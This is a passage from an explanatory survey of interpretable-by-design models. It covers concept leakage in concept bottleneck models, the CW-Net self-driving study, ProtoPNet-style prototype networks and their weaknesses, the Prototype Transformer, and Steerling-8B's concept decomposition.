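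We can't tell from accuracy whether any of these methods has worked. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that a bottleneck of random, meaningless "concepts" can be about as accurate as a real one. Suppose a network describes each bird internally with two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. A developer picks weights at random and defines "yellow belly" as $0.5a_1 + 1.2a_2$ and "black crown" as $-0.8a_1 + 0.3a_2$. Anyone who knows both concept values can solve the two equations for $a_1$ and $a_2$, so a label predictor can recover everything the original network used. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of internal numbers, but these tend to vary together in a limited number of ways, so a modest number of random mixtures may be enough.

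### How a concept leaks

The lender's "missed payments" variable, which also encoded an address, was a hypothetical example of leakage. Joint training can cause leakage unintentionally because a concept's value can be any number between 0 and 1, not just "yes" or "no".

Suppose that an irregular border is a sign of melanoma but is not among the model's concepts. When a lesion has streaks, the encoder could score the streaks concept at 0.9 if the border is irregular and 0.6 if it is smooth. Both scores are above 0.5, so they count as a correct "yes" for streaks. The concept loss is slightly higher than if the encoder gave 1 to both, but the label predictor can now tell the two kinds of lesion apart, so the loss on the answers falls. If it falls by enough, joint training favours this encoder.

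The label predictor might then learn the formula $s = 10\hat c_{\text{streaks}} - 8$. A lesion with an irregular border gets a 73% probability of melanoma, and one with a smooth border gets 12%. A dermatologist examines the smooth lesion, agrees that it has streaks, and sets the concept to 1. The probability rises to 88%. The dermatologist was right about the streaks, but the change erased the information about the border that the predicted value had carried.

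Independent training avoids teaching the label predictor this trick, since the predictor trains on the true concepts, which are all 0 or 1. Sequential training is less safe. The frozen encoder was not trained to encode the border, but its values may still vary with it, and the label predictor can learn to use that variation.

Missing concepts are one cause of leakage. Moreau and colleagues list two more from earlier research: giving the concept loss too little weight and using a label predictor of the wrong form. A weighted sum, for example, cannot express the rule that streaks indicate melanoma only when dots are also present. Joint training may compensate by lowering the value for streaks whenever there are no dots, so that the value for streaks also carries information about dots.

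### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini and Chakraborti, 2025) introduced separate scores for leakage about the label and leakage between concepts. Both scores use *entropy* and *mutual information*. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. A label equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, written $I$, is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

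Concept-task leakage compares what a true concept $u$ and the model's value for it, $\hat u$, reveal about the label $y$. A negative result counts as 0:

$$\text{concept-task leakage} = \frac{I(\hat u; y) - I(u; y)}{H(y)}$$

Suppose half the lesions in a dataset are melanomas, so the label has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing whether a lesion truly has streaks provides 0.3 bits about the label, but the model's value for streaks provides 0.5. The leakage is $(0.5 - 0.3)/1 = 0.2$, which means the model's value carries information besides the presence of streaks that removes an extra fifth of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

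Inter-concept leakage does the same for a pair of concepts, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{inter-concept leakage} = \frac{I(\hat u; \hat v) - I(u; v)}{\sqrt{H(\hat u)\,H(\hat v)}}$$

Streaks and dots may really occur together, so the score subtracts $I(u; v)$. If the true concepts share 0.1 bits, the predicted ones share 0.4 bits, and each predicted concept has an entropy of 1 bit, the score is 0.3.

Parisini and Chakraborti found that the scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people intervene on its concepts, and predict it better than earlier measures do. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a concept is free of leaked information. If detection errors remove 0.1 bits of information about the label from the "streaks" value and leakage adds 0.1 bits, the score is 0. Both scores can also miss information that exists only in a combination of concept values. For example, tiny variations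 in two concept values might indicate melanoma when they match, even though neither variation means anything alone and the two are unrelated overall.

### The dispute over incomplete concepts

A set of concepts is incomplete if the input contains information about the label that the concepts leave out, that is, if $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$. For instance, a model that identifies animals without a concept for scales will recognise reptiles poorly. Researchers disagree about whether such a model should be allowed to leak.

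Moreau and colleagues want to remove leakage because it can lead people to trust wrong decisions and can make correct interventions worsen the answer. They trained a joint model to sort news articles by topic from a picture and a short text. It was right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.5% for a similar model without a bottleneck. Concepts it detected poorly leaked more information about the topic, and concepts that leaked about the topic also tended to leak about each other.

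They therefore added a penalty for concept-task leakage to the loss, and replaced the label predictor's fixed weights with a curve for each concept, much like a generalised additive model. The penalty is the squared difference between how much the predicted concepts reveal about the label and how much the true concepts do, so it also discourages concepts that reveal too little. In their experiments, this model had the best balance of accurate answers, accurate concepts and low leakage. But the "true" concepts were similarity scores that other models calculated for a list of concepts proposed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so a model can match them perfectly and still use a concept differently from a person.

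Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concepts are normal in practice and that nobody will use a much less accurate model just because it doesn't leak. The paper defends what it calls *benign leakage*, which has to meet two conditions. The extra information must cover what the concepts leave out, and the information about each named concept must sit in the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

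$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } L_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

The notation $C := c$ means that training sets every concept to its true value before the label predictor answers. The model therefore has to learn to give good answers after a person has corrected it.

The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of their concepts. One model had 500 unnamed values in its bottleneck as well as the 22 named concepts, and was trained with a large weight on $L_{\text{int}}$. It identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts. Both models detected the concepts about equally well. The larger model also improved when people corrected its concepts, while some leaky models trained without $L_{\text{int}}$ did not.

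Espinosa Zarlenga then compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, almost as many as between two training runs of the model without the unnamed values. The paper argues from this that anyone who calls the smaller model interpretable should also call the larger one interpretable.

That comparison leaves out the combined effect of the unnamed values, and five hundred small weights can easily outweigh five large ones. The accuracies alone imply that the two models gave different answers for at least a quarter of the birds, although they detected the same concepts about equally well. For many of those birds, the named concepts probably can't explain the larger model's answer.

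Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with incomplete concepts even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. The first point is fair, but the second confuses the model's reasons with the structure of what it models. If a model doesn't leak, its concepts account for every answer it gives, including the wrong ones, even though they can't fully account for which species the bird really is.

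In 2025, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took a position between the two. They accepted that extra information about the label can be useful when the concepts are incomplete, as long as the designer controls it, but they considered leakage between concepts always undesirable.

If the designer keeps the extra information in separate unnamed values, called a residual, the model can show how much they contributed to each answer. A doctor then knows when the named concepts explain little. If the information is inside the value for "streaks", the doctor gets a false reason and no warning. The 500 unnamed values could meet the first standard if the model showed their contribution. Espinosa Zarlenga also concedes that leakage can seriously damage interventions when new data differ from the training data, which is a good reason to retest a leaky model before using it in another hospital.

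### CW-Net and the self-driving car

The most realistic test of a concept bottleneck so far took place in a car. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional built around an existing planner, the part of the system that chooses the car's path.

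The original planner receives a description of the scene from the car's perception system and generates 146 possible paths. It combines each path with a summary of the scene into a list of numbers, $z_i$. A final layer turns $z_i$ into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned to score paths from 80 hours of expert driving.

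CW-Net replaces the final layer with a concept classifier $C$ followed by a new scoring layer $R'$:

$$\text{chosen path} = \arg\max_i \; R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

The classifier gives values for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". A screen shows the driver these values as percentages. Training updates only the two new layers of the planner, and gives equal weight to predicting the concepts correctly and choosing the same path as the original planner. The two training sets contained 500,000 and 3 million scenarios.

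In simulation, CW-Net's driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1% on every measure. Its concept recognition was much less reliable. On average, it detected 77% of the cases where a concept applied, but when it reported a concept it was right only 23% of the time. It recognised slow driving well but hardly recognised cyclists at all. Kenny and colleagues argue that concepts the model recognises poorly can still be informative, since a planner that cannot tell red lights from green may fail to stop for that reason.

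They call the explanations causally faithful because the scoring layer receives only the concepts. That satisfies Guide Labs' nativeness condition, but it doesn't show that the concepts match their names. The paper describes the labels as types of scenario, not properties of individual paths. If so, a perfect classifier would give all 146 paths in a scene the same concept values, and the scoring layer couldn't choose between them. Yet CW-Net chooses about as well as the original planner, so its concept values must differ between paths in ways the labels don't describe, which is leakage.

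#### The track tests

Kenny and colleagues put the system in a real car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. They did not plan the surprising events. Tomov explains in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the team used an earlier, experimental planner with notable gaps.

In one place, the car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked cars and switched self-driving back on, the value fell and the car set off. This test used a different version of the system, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring layer and did not influence the car. The explanation was therefore post hoc, though moving the car gave some independent support for it.

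Elsewhere, the car repeatedly stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with a similar rise in that value. The cone was therefore not necessary for the stops. The result fits the idea that the planner misclassified the scene as one with a stopped vehicle. A more direct test would have been to set that concept to zero and check whether the planned path changed.

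In the most serious test, the driver repeatedly switched on self-driving while approaching a cyclist. The car always stopped safely, as if it had recognised the cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over time and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the planner to use information about cyclists, so it chose paths that would have hit the person. A separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time. The low value on the screen gave the driver a reason to doubt the apparently perfect stops, but it could also have meant that only the concept classifier had failed, so the team had to examine the records to find the cause.

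#### The user studies

Kenny and colleagues tested whether other people would draw the same conclusions by showing recordings of the three events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. Participants chose a reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed, first without the concepts and then with them. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved their account of the car's behaviour, either by choosing the right reason or by becoming more confident in the right one or less confident in the wrong one. Those who improved also tended to make better predictions. But some of the improvement may have come from seeing each event a second time, because no comparison group watched twice without the concepts.

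A larger study did have a comparison group. The team collected recordings on public roads in Las Vegas and used six surprising and six ordinary events from them. Of the 99 participants whose answers counted, 51 saw the concepts and 48 saw the car's speed and steering. They answered questions about what information the car was using, why it acted as it did, and what it would do in a different situation.

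For surprising events, the group that saw the concepts did better on all three kinds of question. The smallest improvement was in predicting the car's behaviour, where the groups' averages differed by 0.61 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, the average participant with concepts did better than about 73% of the comparison group.

The paper reports no significant differences for ordinary events. However, the group with the concepts scored about half a standard deviation lower on the question of why the car acted as it did. With groups of this size, that difference would be significant at the usual 5% level without the correction for multiple comparisons, so the study does not rule out that concepts confuse people when nothing unusual is happening.

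The Las Vegas recordings are also limited because the concepts on the screen could not have caused what the car did. For safety, a person drove while CW-Net ran in the background, and the researchers selected moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's earlier mistakes. The study shows that people can use the display to form the intended explanation of the car's behavior, but only the track tests provide evidence about whether that explanation is true.

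Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net prevents crashes. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the developers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested in a few situations with one kind of planner. Drivers also needed time to make sense of the percentages, and they may not have that time if the car is about to hit a cyclist.

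## Making a model decide by comparison with stored examples

A concept bottleneck works only if somebody can name and label the concepts. Experts often explain a judgement by pointing to an earlier case instead. A birdwatcher may compare the wing in one photograph with the wing in another, and radiologists compare a suspicious shadow with typical tumours. A neural network can use this *case-based reasoning* if it stores parts of training images as *prototypes* and bases its decision on how closely a new image matches them.

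The best-known network of this kind is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* for recognising birds. Its training photographs need to be labelled only with each bird's species, so nobody has to label the wings or heads.

### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

An ordinary image network, the encoder, divides a photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers, 128 or more. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and each species has ten prototypes. ProtoPNet compares a prototype $p_j$ with every patch $z$ and keeps the best match:

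$$s_j = \max_z \; \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The squared distance $\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two lists. The similarity $s_j$ is large when this distance is small and approaches zero as the distance grows. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero.

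Suppose a toy version describes each patch with only two numbers and sets $\epsilon$ to 0.0001. A photograph has two patches, a head at (0.9, 0.3) and a wing at (0.3, 0.6). The model has three prototypes:

| Prototype | Closest patch | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Woodpecker head (0.9, 0.2) | head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing (0.3, 0.8) | wing | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Sparrow head (0.9, 0.8) | head | 0.25 | 1.61 |

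The last layer gives each species a weighted sum of the similarities. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker scores 4.61 + 3.26 = 7.87 and the sparrow 1.61. Converted to probabilities, these scores give the woodpecker a 99.8% chance. The model can show the reader each matched pair of patches and the points it added to the score.

Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the loss has a term that pulls at least one patch of each image towards a prototype of the image's species, and another that pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The last layer stays fixed at this stage, with weights of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.

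The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species. If the woodpecker-head prototype had reached (0.91, 0.18) and the nearest woodpecker patch was at (0.9, 0.2), the prototype would move there. The picture shown to the reader then corresponds exactly to the numbers in the calculation. Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a confident, correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little.

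The third stage adjusts the last layer and pushes the negative weights towards zero. This makes the model less likely to identify a woodpecker mainly because it doesn't look like a sparrow.

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six encoders on cropped photographs from CUB-200, the bird dataset that most concept bottleneck papers use. It identified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the birds, depending on the encoder. It was more accurate than an ordinary network with the same encoder in two cases, and at worst 3.5 percentage points less accurate. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to some of the best networks of the time, but meant there were up to 30 prototypes per species to inspect.

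### Prototypes in medicine

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) adapts ProtoPNet to mammograms, the X-rays doctors use to look for breast cancer. The model uses 11 prototypes to classify the edge of a mass as spiculated (spiky), indistinct or circumscribed (sharply outlined). It then estimates the risk of cancer from the three edge scores alone. A high spiculated score raises the estimate, and high scores for the other two lower it.

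Plain ProtoPNet seemed accurate on this task but matched parts of the image with no medical relevance. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the mass's edge on 30 images, and the team penalised prototypes for matching anything outside the marked area. For the other training images, the penalty applied to matches outside the mass. The team also scored each prototype by the average of its top 5% of matching patches instead of its single best match.

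In testing, 94% of the most strongly matching pixels fell within the mass, compared with 51% for plain ProtoPNet. Only 41% fell on the part of the edge that the radiologist considered relevant, so a doctor shown a match would often still look at the wrong part of the mass.

The new model classified edges about as well as an opaque network. Given one malignant and one benign mass, it assigned the higher risk to the malignant one 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the opaque network and 91% for radiologists. With only 75 test images, the 95% confidence interval for the 84% is 74% to 94%, so the readable model could be losing no accuracy or quite a lot. The team also excluded masses with obscured edges, about half of the collection, because these edges are a poor guide to cancer.

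*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a related model that recognises seizures and several seizure-like patterns by comparing whole EEG recordings with prototypes. Eight medical professionals who were not EEG experts classified the same 100 recordings with and without the model's help, two weeks apart. Their average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. But the screen showed the model's predicted probabilities as well as a similar recording, and no group saw the probabilities alone, so the prototypes may not have contributed to the improvement.

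### Similarity to the network and to a person

ProtoPNet's score depends only on its prototypes, so its explanations meet Guide Labs' nativeness condition. The interpretation condition is harder to meet because the encoder is opaque and can assign nearly the same numbers to two patches that don't look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this by altering photographs too slightly for people to notice. They tried to make ProtoPNet match a prototype to the wrong place, such as a bird's head to another bird's stomach. They succeeded for at least one of the top five prototypes on 99.5% of 200 correctly classified photographs with one encoder and 93% with another. Training the network to resist such changes reduced these success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from nearly 80% to below 60%.

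Someone has to design those changes deliberately, but Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment tested a flaw that could easily occur by accident, for example if a hospital combined images from two machines. They saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person. The trained networks identified 80% to 82% of test birds when photographs of the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% when none were. They had learned to use traces of compression to recognise species, while the display still showed one bird part matched with another. This is much like leakage in a concept bottleneck, because the similarity carries information that the reader cannot see in the picture.

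Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, raised accuracy on the original photographs to between 76% and 78%. It also made the similarities more stable but did not solve the problem completely. A developer can use this remedy only after discovering that compression is the problem.

A prototype network can classify birds using prototypes that don't show birds. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) took ProtoViT, a later prototype network, and replaced its bird prototypes with the patches of car photographs that the encoder considered most similar. After further training, three versions of the network identified 77.8% to 85.7% of the birds, compared with 84.5% to 87.2% before the replacement. One version matched a bird's eye to a headlight. This shows that high accuracy is poor evidence that the prototypes make sense, as Schmalwasser and colleagues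 also found for random concepts.

Even sensible prototypes can mislead if the display shows only the strongest matches. Suppose the toy model also had a sparrow wing. An image might score 4.61 for the woodpecker head, 0.5 for the woodpecker wing and 3 for each sparrow prototype. The woodpecker head is still the best match, but the model predicts sparrow because the sparrow scores total 6 and the woodpecker scores total 5.11. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) gives a similar counterexample and proposes explanations that provably contain enough information to determine the prediction. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to other prototype networks.

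### The HIVE study

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people judge a model's answers. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering four methods. These included two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree), and GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces saliency maps. They hid the species names in the bird tasks so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

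In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions, but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. If a model were right 80 times in 100, a user accepting answers at these rates would accept about 59 of the right answers, reject the other 21, and accept about 11 of the wrong ones. Just under 85% of the accepted answers would be right, a small improvement on the 80% from accepting everything.

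In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On images the models had classified correctly, participants chose the right answer 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with GradCAM. GradCAM's post-hoc explanations were therefore more useful for this task than the built-in explanations of the other two, although that does not make them more faithful.

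Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's own scores was almost zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they found no significant correlation, but judging by the reported p-values, they compared only about ten pairs of numbers, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The participants were not bird experts, and they saw simplified explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the similarity scores, separated the prototypes by class in a way the models do not, and asked for finer ratings than people can reliably give. These are good reasons not to treat 54.5% as a measure of what a trained user could achieve with the full display, but they do not apply to Hoffmann and colleagues' results, which involved no human ratings.

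People may value explanations that do not help them much. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study said they would give up a model with explanations only for a more accurate one. On average, they wanted it to be at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk uses.

### Proposed repairs

Many later designs try to make prototypes clearer. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on models of this kind. A common complaint is that a single patch doesn't show whether its colour, shape or texture matters. ProtoConcepts shows several patches for each prototype, and LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture. ProtoPFaith uses Shapley values to find which pixels contributed to a match, since the highlighted region may not be the one that mattered.

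PIP-Net trains its encoder on pairs of altered copies of the same image and rewards it for describing both in the same way. It is also meant to abstain when nothing in an image matches its prototypes. But when Baniecki and Biecek showed bird photographs to PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions or bone X-rays, the networks treated about 65% of the photographs as familiar and never abstained.

Other methods let people remove bad prototypes. ProtoPDebug penalises the network for relearning a prototype that a user has rejected. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) uses the idea of many near-best models to let users edit a trained ProtoPNet in real time. These methods depend on the user recognising a bad prototype, which would have been difficult in the compression experiment because the pictures looked right.

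Progress on the similarity problem is hard to measure. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) selects prototypes that are on average 17% closer to the input than those of the best earlier method, across five datasets. However, the distances come from two formulas that imitate human judgements of similarity, and no people took part in the evaluation. Elhadri and colleagues consider the gap between human and model similarity unresolved, and they do not think these models are yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation. They suggest, among other things, naming the prototypes, as in a concept bottleneck, so that a developer could compare each one with human labels.

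### The Prototype Transformer

In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) built a language model that uses prototypes. Most language models are transformers, which predict the next word or piece of a word from the text so far. They use *self-attention*, in which each position in the text draws information directly from earlier positions. In each layer, the Prototype Transformer, or ProtoT, instead sends this information through 32 channels, each controlled by a prototype.

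Let $x_j$ be the model's list of numbers for position $j$. A "write gate" compares $x_j$ with all 32 prototypes and divides a total weight of 1 among them, so that channel $k$ gets the share $w_{jk}$. At position $i$, the channel contains a weighted average of everything before it:

$$m_k(i) = \frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,V(x_j)}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}}$$

Here $V$ is a learned transformation, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight of older text decays. With $\beta_k = 0.9$, a word's weight halves about every 6.6 positions. A "read gate" compares the current position with the prototypes and sets how much to take from each channel. Each channel holds only one average, so mixing unrelated subjects blurs them, which favours specialised prototypes.

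These prototypes, unlike ProtoPNet's, are not stored examples. Training never projects them onto real text, so a person has to guess what each one represents from the passages that activate it most. Steerling-8B, however, can retrieve similar training text. The final prediction is also not a weighted sum of the prototypes, because other parts of each layer also pass information forward.

The largest ProtoT had 12 layers and was trained on 250 million words and word pieces, a tiny dataset by current language-model standards. Its *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each step, was 29.5. An ordinary transformer of the same size reached 25.8, and two other designs that avoid standard self-attention reached 26.5 and 31.5. On a set of language-understanding tasks, ProtoT scored 67.6 and the ordinary transformer 71.6. Smaller versions of ProtoT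 also performed poorly on long texts. When the maximum length doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 pieces, ProtoT's perplexity rose from 80.7 to 83.0, while the ordinary transformer's fell slightly. Making ProtoT wider mostly fixed this.

To test whether the prototypes had clear meanings, Yordanov and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the ten passages that activated each one most strongly and had it rate how clearly one theme stood out, from 1 to 10. ProtoT's prototypes averaged 6.5, the better of two sets of features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the ordinary transformer averaged 5.9, and a meaningless baseline averaged 3.2. But GPT-5.1 also found an average of nearly four unrelated themes per prototype, so a one-word label would usually leave something out. Yordanov and colleagues warn against treating the labels as more than approximations.

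They also intervened on individual prototypes, which is better evidence that the prototypes affect the output. Disrupting one associated with women reduced the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, while disrupting an unrelated prototype had almost no effect. Perplexity on the test sentences hardly changed, so the disruption had little effect on the model's other predictions. But the average reduction across all the sentences was only 3.1%. The model must usually have had other ways to predict the word, and a reader who looked only at that prototype would miss them.

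## Training a language model whose predictions pass through named concepts

Before training Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, Guide Labs drew up a list of 33,732 named concepts and labelled the training text with them. It then trained the model to detect these concepts and use them in its predictions. In the Prototype Transformer, by contrast, the prototypes took on their meanings during training, and people had to guess afterwards what to call them. Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents the model as the first language model whose output can all be traced to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

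Earlier language models used similar ideas on a smaller scale. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe CB-LLM, which combines a concept bottleneck with an unlabelled channel, and Backpack models, which give each word several fixed lists of numbers for its different senses. They note that extra channels make a model more capable but make its explanations match its computation less closely. Steerling-8B also has extra channels, so a reader needs to know how much of each prediction comes from the named concepts.

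### Labelling the training text

More than a trillion *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads, were too many for people to label, so Madsen and colleagues built an automatic system called Atlas. They cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had another language model, Mistral Small 3.1, give each chunk about 10 to 15 tags. The model produced 14 million different tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident", which a clustering program sorted by meaning into 80,000 groups. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent groups, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until about 33,600 concepts remained. The other 126 labels cover tone, references to demographic groups and a few alignment-related categories.

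A smaller model learned from 2.3 million of these chunks and then labelled the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks. Mistral graded the smaller model's labels on held-out chunks from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and the average grade was 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count a grade of 2, which means only a tangential connection, as a success because they wanted Atlas to miss as little as possible. Many of the labels Steerling-8B learned from were therefore loosely related to the text. Mistral was also grading labels derived from its own tags, though people who graded small samples from the earlier stages gave slightly higher grades than Mistral did.

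### The blind study of concept names

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues had people check the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest *lift* (a word's frequency in text labelled with the concept divided by its frequency in all text). If "olive" is one word in 500 in chunks labelled "Mediterranean cuisine" and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 200. Nine people saw only the lists, made up a name for each, and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. Of the lists they rated, 55% received a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% received a 1 or 2.

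Eight people then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name. The Atlas names averaged 3.98, and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of related but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team had chosen them. In paired comparisons, an Atlas name had a 62% chance of outscoring a human one (95% confidence interval: 58% to 66%).

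The names therefore suit the word lists. But the lists came from the labelled text, so the study could not show whether the variable called "Mediterranean cuisine" inside Steerling-8B represents only that. In a closer test, Mistral judged whether the tokens that each concept makes more likely match its name, and a sample of concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5. Even a concept that makes the right words more likely can leak other information, as when the "streaks" value also encoded a lesion's border.

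### Splitting the hidden state

At each position, a language model summarises the text in a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, $h$. Steerling-8B's has 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies them by a set of weights $W_y$ for each possible token $y$ and adds up the results to get that token's score. Before doing so, Steerling-8B splits the hidden state into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

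The first part, $\hat k$, comes from the named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and a *direction*, a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results. The second part, $\hat u$, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, whose meanings the model learns on its own. The final version uses only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is everything else.

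Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way. Suppose a token scores 5.0, of which named concepts contribute 2.5, unnamed concepts 1.8 and the residual 0.7. Madsen and colleagues calculate the *concept contribution* in the same way as the loan classifier's coverage:

$$\frac{|2.5| + |1.8|}{|2.5| + |1.8| + |0.7|} = 86\%$$

The three parts add up to exactly 5.0 only because the model calculates the residual as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. Even with random concepts, the residual would make up the difference and the sum would still be exact.

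A forum post about the launch, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts did not cause its outputs. The formula gives this objection some support, because the three parts add back up to $h$, and so the finished model makes the same predictions as it would without the split unless someone changes one of the parts. Training somewhat reduces this risk by randomly blanking out some of the residual, so the model learns to predict partly without it. The exact sum would hold whether or not this worked, so how well it works depends on the size of each part's share.

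### What the reported 0.876 includes

Steerling-8B's average concept contribution was 0.876 before its final training on instructions. This figure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. In the example, named concepts account for half of the score. If they contributed 0.2 and unnamed concepts 4.1, the concept contribution would still be 86%, but a reader who knew only the named concepts could explain 4% of the score. Even a small residual can determine which of two words with similar scores is chosen, as it determined the outcome in the lender's close case.

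People can name some of the other concepts later. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode (the garbled symbols that appear when software decodes text incorrectly). People guess these names from examples, as they do when labeling a sparse autoencoder's features.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the finished model using the violation measure, which would be 0 if the output depended only on the chosen concepts. It fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 of the named concepts, and they concluded that predictions depend almost entirely on about 1.5% of the named list. The test gives limited support for this conclusion because they left the unnamed concepts out of the computation, so it cannot show how much predictions depend on them. A large enough set of meaningless concepts might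 also pass the test, because it can preserve nearly everything in the hidden state, as Schmalwasser's random concepts did in image models. Five hundred concepts are also too many for a person to follow, and keeping only 16 made the predictions worse.

Removing the residual would have raised the concept contribution of Guide Labs' model to 100% by definition. Madsen and colleagues tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but kept the residual after accuracy fell from about 36% to 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four endings. Guessing would get 25%.

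### The four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses. The *language-modelling loss* penalises wrong predictions of tokens that training has hidden. The *concept loss* compares the named concepts' activations with the Atlas labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where, so the model combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of concept $c$ at each hidden token $t$:

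$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. One confident token is enough.

The *reconstruction loss* trains the unnamed concepts to match what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correct named concepts, which shrinks the residual. The *independence loss* penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts. It detects only linear relationships, so the unnamed concepts can still duplicate named ones in a nonlinear form.

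To limit leakage, training at first replaces the model's predicted named concepts with the Atlas labels, then gradually lets the model use more of its own predictions. In a small trial, stopping the replacement completely during pretraining left benchmark scores unchanged but lowered the score for how well concepts matched their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5.

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence of how well it detects concepts. Atlas predicted about eight concepts per chunk in its own test. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002, because nearly all the concepts are absent from each chunk.

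### A trained baseline for missing words

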